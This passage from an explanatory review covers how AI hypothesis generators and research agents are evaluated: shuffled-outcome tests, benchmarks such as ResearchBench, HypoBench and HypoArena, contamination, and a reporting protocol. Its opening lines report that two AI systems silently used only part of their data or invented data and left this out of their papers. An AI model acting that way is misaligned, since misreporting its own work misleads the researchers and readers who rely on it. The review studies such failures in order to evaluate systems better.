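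Both systems also used only part of the data they received, or made up new data, without mentioning it in their papers. A reader would have had little chance of noticing. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find such faults, it was right 53.7 per cent of the time with the paper alone (guessing would give 50) and 81.5 per cent when it also had the logs and code. They had planted some of the faults, so the 81.5 per cent figure may not apply to faults that nobody has thought of.

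In a laboratory, the equivalent precaution is to repeat the successful experiment with fresh samples and report the repeat rather than the original result. Keeping the agent's full log also lets a colleague count how many attempts came before the success.

### The shuffled-outcome test

Anyone with records of finished experiments can check whether an agent uses the results it is given. Suppose a laboratory has tested 300 additives for epoxy and never published the data.

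1. Describe each additive by its composition, particle size and shape, and leave out the outcome. Code names alone would not work, because a result for "additive 17" gives no information about "additive 18".
2. Give the agent the same ten additives to start with in every run. Then let it choose ten more in each of five further rounds, while a program looks up the energy that each washer absorbed.
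3. Run it ten times with the true energies. Run it ten more times with the energies shuffled among the ten additives of each round, and another ten with no energies at all.
4. In every run, count how many of the 50 additives that the agent chose are truly among the best 30. Choosing at random would find about five.
5. For comparison, write a short program that always picks the untested additives most similar to the best ones so far, and give it the true energies.

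| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| True results beat none, and shuffled results do worst | The agent learns from results |
| All three score the same, well above five | The agent relies on what it already knew |
| True results are no better than none, but shuffled results do worse | The agent reacts to results without gaining from them |
| The short program beats the agent | Use the program after the first round |

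Ten runs can reveal only a fairly large effect. If each run with true results is paired with a run with shuffled results and there is no real difference, the runs with true results will do better in nine or more of the ten pairs only about 1 per cent of the time. Detecting a benefit as small as the one in AssayBench-Loop would take many more runs.

A laboratory in the middle of a project can run a smaller version of this test in an hour. It can give the agent the latest results in one session and, in a new session, the same results with the successes and failures swapped, then compare the experiments the agent proposes. Repeating both sessions a few times would help separate the effect of the results from the usual variation between proposals. Robin's code is public, so someone could tell Robin that exendin-4, another drug from the first list, had increased phagocytosis and that Y-27632 had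 failed. If Robin still ranked ripasudil near the top, the first experiment probably contributed little to its discovery.

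## Evaluating a hypothesis generator as a whole

A laboratory that can test a dozen hypotheses a year takes a long time to find out which of two generators is better. Developers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic score. A benchmark can cover a thousand hypotheses in a day, but it needs a standard to score them against. The standard can be a published paper, a rule that researchers planted in the data, or a judge's opinion of the hypotheses, and each of these favours a different kind of generator.

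### Recovering published hypotheses

One approach is to hide a published hypothesis and test whether a model can reconstruct it. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later. A language model split each paper into a research question, a summary of earlier work, the hypothesis, and two or three "inspirations" (earlier papers whose ideas the hypothesis combines). Five doctoral students checked how the model had split 62 of the papers and found no major mistakes in 92 per cent of them.

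| Task | Best model | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the true inspirations from about 75 papers | GPT-4o | 46% | 4% |
| Write the hypothesis, given the true inspirations | Qwen Plus | 57% of the maximum | |
| Prefer the real hypothesis to an alternative | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 50% |

These are the newest published scores, but all the models date from 2024.

GPT-4o's result for inspirations is impressive because it found four times as many as a model that only recognised the topic and then picked at random would have. About 25 of the wrong papers were close to the topic, so such a model, picking 3 of 27 or 28 papers, would have found about 11 per cent of the inspirations.

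Liu and colleagues argue that a model that solved all three tasks perfectly would also solve discovery perfectly, and they describe current models as potential "research hypothesis mines". But errors accumulate from task to task. If GPT-4o finds each inspiration 46 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has a 21 per cent chance of finding two out of two and a 10 per cent chance of finding three out of three. A working scientist also has to search millions of papers, rather than the 75 used in the test.

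A model scores each written hypothesis from 0 to 5 by how closely it resembles the one in the paper. Full marks require every key point of the published hypothesis, used "nearly identically". A completely different answer to the same question gets 0, even if it would work better. The ranking task has a similar problem, because it treats all 15 alternatives to each real hypothesis as worse, although nobody has tested them.

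### Time-split tests

A time-split test also uses published findings, but the system may read only literature from before a cutoff date, and its score depends on what researchers published afterwards. In *BIODISCO*, Ke, George and colleagues (2025) ran two such tests on BioDisco, a team of agents that searches papers and a biomedical knowledge graph, then criticises and revises its hypotheses.

In one test, BioDisco generated hypotheses on 134 topics from papers published in August 2023. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end in September 2021, and had access only to papers published up to December 2022. Embeddings of the generated and published hypotheses had a median similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

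The dates in this test make leaks unlikely, but the comparison is too easy. A hypothesis that gets the direction of an effect wrong still shares most of its words with the published one, so it would probably score far above 0.34. A better baseline would be the published hypothesis with its direction reversed. If BioDisco's hypotheses were no closer to the original than this reversed version, the similarity would reflect a shared topic rather than a correct prediction.

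The other test used 300 pairs from TruthHypo, the set of relations between chemicals, genes and diseases. The team left out the pairs with no relation, so BioDisco had to predict only whether each relation was positive or negative, and guessing would get half right. BioDisco was right for 90 per cent of the chemical–gene pairs, 83 per cent of the gene–gene pairs and 82 per cent of the disease–gene pairs.

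BioDisco's score on TruthHypo is clear, but the test does not cleanly separate the relations to be predicted from the information available to the system. TruthHypo's relations first appeared in 2024 or later, but BioDisco could read papers up to December 2024, and its model, GPT-4.1, was trained on data up to June 2024. BioDisco could therefore have already seen some of the answers. Scoring only the relations that first appeared after December 2024 would remove this problem.

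*BioVerge* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) kept the dates further apart. Its 177 test relations concern diabetes and first appeared in 2024 in leading journals. The agents could search only earlier literature and used GPT-4o mini, whose training data end in October 2023. For each pair, such as a heavy metal and an eye disease, the agent had to choose a type of relation, such as "cause" or "treat".

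| Set-up | Relation was new | Relation matched the later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent | 100% | 38% |
| One prompt with relevant articles | 93% | 43% |
| One prompt without articles | 94% | 37% |

The agent checked and revised its own proposals, but it predicted later findings less often than a single prompt containing the articles. Its novelty score was perfect, but most wrong answers would also count as new, because a relation qualified if the earlier literature did not record it for that pair.

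### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test answers in a model's training data or in the documents it retrieves. A contaminated test can measure memory instead of prediction. The usual defence is to test the model only on papers published after its cut-off date, when its training data end. This helps, but answers can still reach the model in several ways.

- **Overlapping dates.** *HindSight* (2026) describes a test that compares generated ideas with papers from the 30 months after June 2023. The training data of its model, Llama 3.3 70B, run to December 2023, so they may include papers from the first six months of the test period. The paper calls these six months a margin against leaks, but a margin helps only if the training data end before the test period starts.
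- **Preprints.** A paper published in August may have been online for a year. Physicists, mathematicians and astronomers routinely post their papers before publication, and ResearchBench covers all three fields.
- **Unknown cut-off dates.** Three of the models in ResearchBench have no official cut-off date.
- **Live search.** An agent with access to the web can find the paper itself, or a news article about it.
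- **Hindsight in the question.** One ResearchBench paper proposes a film that absorbs terahertz radiation, made from a grating of a metal alloy. The extracted question is how to design an absorber that is tunable, easy to make, sensitive and able to absorb in several bands. The paper reports all four properties for its film, so the question already describes the solution.

Liu and colleagues checked for contamination by repeating their tests on papers published after July 2024. The scores for finding inspirations and writing hypotheses differed from those on the full set by less than 1.5 percentage points, which is good evidence that memory contributed little. But the full set includes these later papers, which makes any difference look smaller.

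The ranking scores changed more. Nine of 11 models did better on the later papers, but the share of pairs that DeepSeek-V3 ranked correctly in both orders fell from 76 to 72 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and has no official cut-off date, so its training data may include some of the earlier papers. A drop of this size in one model could also be due to chance. Comparing earlier and later papers cannot reveal hindsight in the questions, because it affects both groups equally.

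Another quick check is to give the model only the research question and ask for the title of the source paper. A model that can name the paper has probably seen it. The registry numbers that models returned in Fezzi's test on cancer trials are the same kind of evidence. However, a model that can't name the paper can still use knowledge from it.

The strongest defence is to collect the hypotheses before anyone knows the answers. A developer can deposit them in a public archive today and score them in two years. By then the system will be out of date, but the result will still show how far to trust similar tests on old papers.

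### True ideas that count as errors

Even without leaks, a time-split test counts a hypothesis as correct only if someone pursued it and published the result. Suppose a generator uses the literature up to the end of 2023 to propose 50 additives for toughening epoxy. By the end of 2026, papers have reported that four of them work. The test counts the other 46 as errors, giving a success rate of 8 per cent. If a laboratory then tests those 46 and finds that 21 of them also work, the true rate is (4 + 21) / 50 = 50 per cent.

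The generator might have scored higher by proposing more additives that many groups were already studying. More of its proposals would then have appeared in papers by 2026, but those groups would have found the additives without its help. BioVerge probably increases the advantage of choosing popular topics by taking its answers only from leading journals.

Faults in the literature also affect the results of such tests. A system gets credit for predicting a published finding that later fails to replicate, and usually gets none for correctly predicting a null result that nobody wrote up. Ke and colleagues' version of TruthHypo contained no pairs without a relation, so it could not give credit for predicting a null result. A related problem, which Ke and colleagues acknowledge, is that a hypothesis can be valuable to a field even if experiments eventually disprove it.

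### Planted answers

Researchers can avoid depending on the literature by using synthetic tasks, in which they choose a set of rules, generate data that follow them and ask a system to work out the rules. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes five groups of such tasks, alongside seven groups based on real data such as hotel reviews. In one synthetic task, an invented college admits applicants with an A in mathematics, and the model has to discover this rule from descriptions of accepted and rejected applicants.

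The score, called the hypothesis discovery rate, is

HDR = (true features found / all true features) × average correctness of their described effects.

If the college considers four features and a model finds three, with an average correctness of 0.8, the score is 3/4 × 0.8 = 0.6. GPT-4o does the marking. Two people independently marked a sample of 100, and they agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, though less closely than with each other. The formula doesn't penalize false hypotheses, so a system can raise its score by proposing more hypotheses.

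With one feature and clean data, the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, found 93.8 per cent of the planted hypotheses. Its score fell to 40 per cent when the outcomes contained random errors, to 38.3 per cent when the data included irrelevant features, and to 38.8 per cent when the rules combined more than two features. Real data usually have all three complications at once. The February 2026 version of the paper still covers only four models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do much better.

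All four models guessed more than half of the simplest planted rules for college admission and shoe sales without seeing any data. To separate guessing from discovery, the team reversed the admission rules, so that the college preferred applicants with an F in mathematics. Most models still found the simplest reversed rules, but the average score on the more complex ones fell below 15 per cent. Scores on the reversed rules are the better guide for a scientist who hopes to learn something surprising from data.

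*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a newer test with 351 mechanisms planted in 15 large tables of invented data. The test penalises false hypotheses and also gives credit for true ones that nobody planted. The evaluator tells the system only which outcome to explain. The system might propose, for instance, that customers who have bought nothing for 47 days are 6 percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator then changes that variable in the hidden model that generated the data and measures the effect. A claimed effect size must normally be within 10 per cent of the true value.

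The best system, HypAgent, found 51 per cent of the planted mechanisms, and 47 per cent of its distinct proposals were correct. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.47 × 0.51 / (0.47 + 0.51) ≈ 0.49.

The strongest alternative scored 0.35. In most failures, the system identified a relevant variable but described its effect incorrectly. This suggests that scientists should check the stated conditions and sizes of effects more carefully than the choice of variables.

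A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the mechanisms for OpenHypBench, so they may be the kind that language models tend to propose. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) also objects that synthetic settings simplify real observations, and it presents 300 tasks based on real papers and datasets instead. These tasks use realistic data, but they bring back the problem that nobody knows all the right answers.

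### Anomalies without an answer key

Scientists often start from an odd observation that has several possible explanations. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypoArena, which tests hypothesis generators in this situation. Its 988 cases come from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and accident investigations. For each case, GPT-5.4 rewrote the background to a paper or report without its conclusions, and another agent checked that the rewrite didn't reveal them. Specialists examined 60 cases and approved 92 per cent overall, but only 80 per cent of those in biomedicine.

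The model under test reads the facts and proposes hypotheses, each with supporting evidence or a plan for checking it. Scientific cases require one hypothesis, while other cases allow several. An LLM judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, compares two models' answers in both orders. The comparisons also include the hypotheses from the original documents, with their source hidden. A statistical model similar to Elo that allows for ties turns the results into ratings. The latest ratings, from July 2026, cover 15 models, and the table shows four of them.

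| Entry | Average rating | Rating in biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,654 | 1,601 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,653 | 1,609 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,631 | 1,627 |
| Hypotheses from the original documents | 1,591 | 1,569 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,394 | 1,430 |

Three models' hypotheses beat those from the original documents, but nobody tested the explanations, so this does not show that the models' explanations were more often correct. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage because it wrote the cases.

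Specialists also judged 1,500 of the comparisons. They and the judge put about 95 per cent of model pairs in the same order across all fields, but only about three-quarters in biomedicine (Kendall's τ of 0.90 and 0.53). Agreement on the order of models is easier to reach than agreement on a single hypothesis, because errors in individual comparisons partly cancel out.

A small change in the scoring method changed the rankings. Zhong and colleagues had the same judge score each answer from 1 to 5 on the same criteria. In a larger ranking that included versions of the models using structured analysis techniques, the hypotheses from the original documents came eighth of 31 when the judge compared answers in pairs, but first when it scored them directly. Almost all entries averaged between 4 and 5, so small differences in score could move an entry several places. The judge may also prefer longer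 or more varied sets of hypotheses when it sees two side by side, though the rankings alone are not enough to establish this.

### Gemini and GLM in two tests

The results of two models included in both HypoArena and Edwards and colleagues' test on CRISPR screens show how much the choice of evaluation method matters. In the CRISPR test, the models picked genes and were scored on how many real hits they found compared with random picking.

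| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits in CRISPR screens (random picking = 1) | 4.71 | 4.00 |
| HypoArena rating in biomedicine | 1,430 | 1,593 |

Gemini found 18 per cent more hits than GLM in the screens (4.71 / 4.00 ≈ 1.18), but HypoArena's judge clearly preferred GLM's hypotheses. The choice between the two models would therefore depend on which evaluation was used.

Both results can be right, because picking a gene from a list requires no explanation, while HypoArena rewards insight, use of the given facts and a convincing justification. Gemini may be better at identifying the genes that matter but write less persuasive answers. Each test also has a weakness that could have affected its ranking. The screens were already public, so Gemini may have memorized more of the results, and biomedicine is the field in which HypoArena's judge agreed least with specialists.

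A laboratory that wants to choose genes for a screen should give more weight to the CRISPR test, because it measures that same task against real experiments. HypoArena is closer to the task of explaining a strange result, but the laboratory should have its own specialists compare a few answers before relying on the ranking.

### Comparing the methods

Benchmarks require few resources but assess hypotheses only indirectly. Expert panels, execution and laboratory trials require more, and expert panels still measure only opinion. For example, when nine specialists rated BioDisco's hypotheses before and after revision, they judged the revised ones more novel but not clearly easier to verify.

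| Method | What it measures | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of published hypotheses | Resemblance to what people proposed | Low | Marks other good ideas as wrong; contamination |
| Time-split test | Agreement with later publications | Low, but needs a model with an early cut-off | Rewards fashionable ideas; answers leak across the date |
| Synthetic task | Recovery of planted rules | Low | Models can guess rules that match common sense; real data are messier |
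| Open-ended cases | A judge's preference between written answers | Low | Rewards persuasive writing; nobody tests the ideas |
| Expert panel | How promising specialists find the ideas | Several hours per specialist | Specialists can overestimate untested ideas |
| Execution | Whether an idea works when someone carries it out | About 100 hours per idea in the Stanford study | Poor implementation can make a good idea fail |
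| Prospective laboratory trial | Whether predictions hold in new experiments | Weeks or months, plus materials | Few tests; experts' choices hide the generator's own hit rate |

The methods that require few resources are most useful for eliminating weak systems and checking whether a new version has become worse at something. Recovery tests and time-split tests both favour ideas that people published, so good results on both are weaker evidence than good results on one of them and a synthetic task with reversed rules. Replacing specialists with models is risky because *FAME* (2026) reports that LLM evaluators could not reliably tell high-impact research from ordinary papers.

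Before buying a system, a laboratory can run a small trial on its own problems, with a comparison arm so that it can judge the hit rate fairly. If it tests several systems, it can also check whether its ranking of them matches any published ranking.

### A reporting protocol

Readers can interpret a success only if they know what happened to the hypotheses that did not succeed. The following record describes an imaginary test of a generator that proposes additives for epoxy washers. Each entry would take a few minutes to write during the project, but some would be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

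| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Sources, share of full texts, last date | 3,100 papers up to 30 June 2026, 1,200 in full; records of 12 failed experiments |
| Model | Version, cut-off date, search access | Exact version; cut-off January 2026; no live web search |
| Number generated | All runs and proposals, including duplicates | 5 runs, 400 proposals, 310 without duplicates |
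| Checks | Each check and how many proposals it removed | Novelty search removed 60, leaving 250 |
| Judges | Who or what ranked the proposals, and what they knew | Another model compared pairs in both orders and kept the top 40 |
| Selection rule | How the team chose what to test | An engineer removed 9 with unobtainable materials; a program drew 8 of the other 31 at random |
| Tests | Criterion, controls and comparison arm | At least 30 per cent more energy than plain epoxy; 8 additives from an engineer and 8 from a catalogue |
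| Results and failures | Every result, and the cause of each failure if known | 3 of 8 worked, against 2 of 8 and 1 of 8; one test repeated because the resin set too early |

Before the first test, the team should fix the criterion and deposit a dated copy of the selection rule and the full list of proposals. For a commercial system that changes without notice, the team should also save the prompts and raw answers, because the same version may not be available later.

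A program drew the eight additives at random from the 31 proposals that passed the engineer's review, so the hit rate of 3 in 8 is an estimate for those 31, but not for all 400 that the system generated. If the report had mentioned only the three successes, readers could not have calculated a hit rate.
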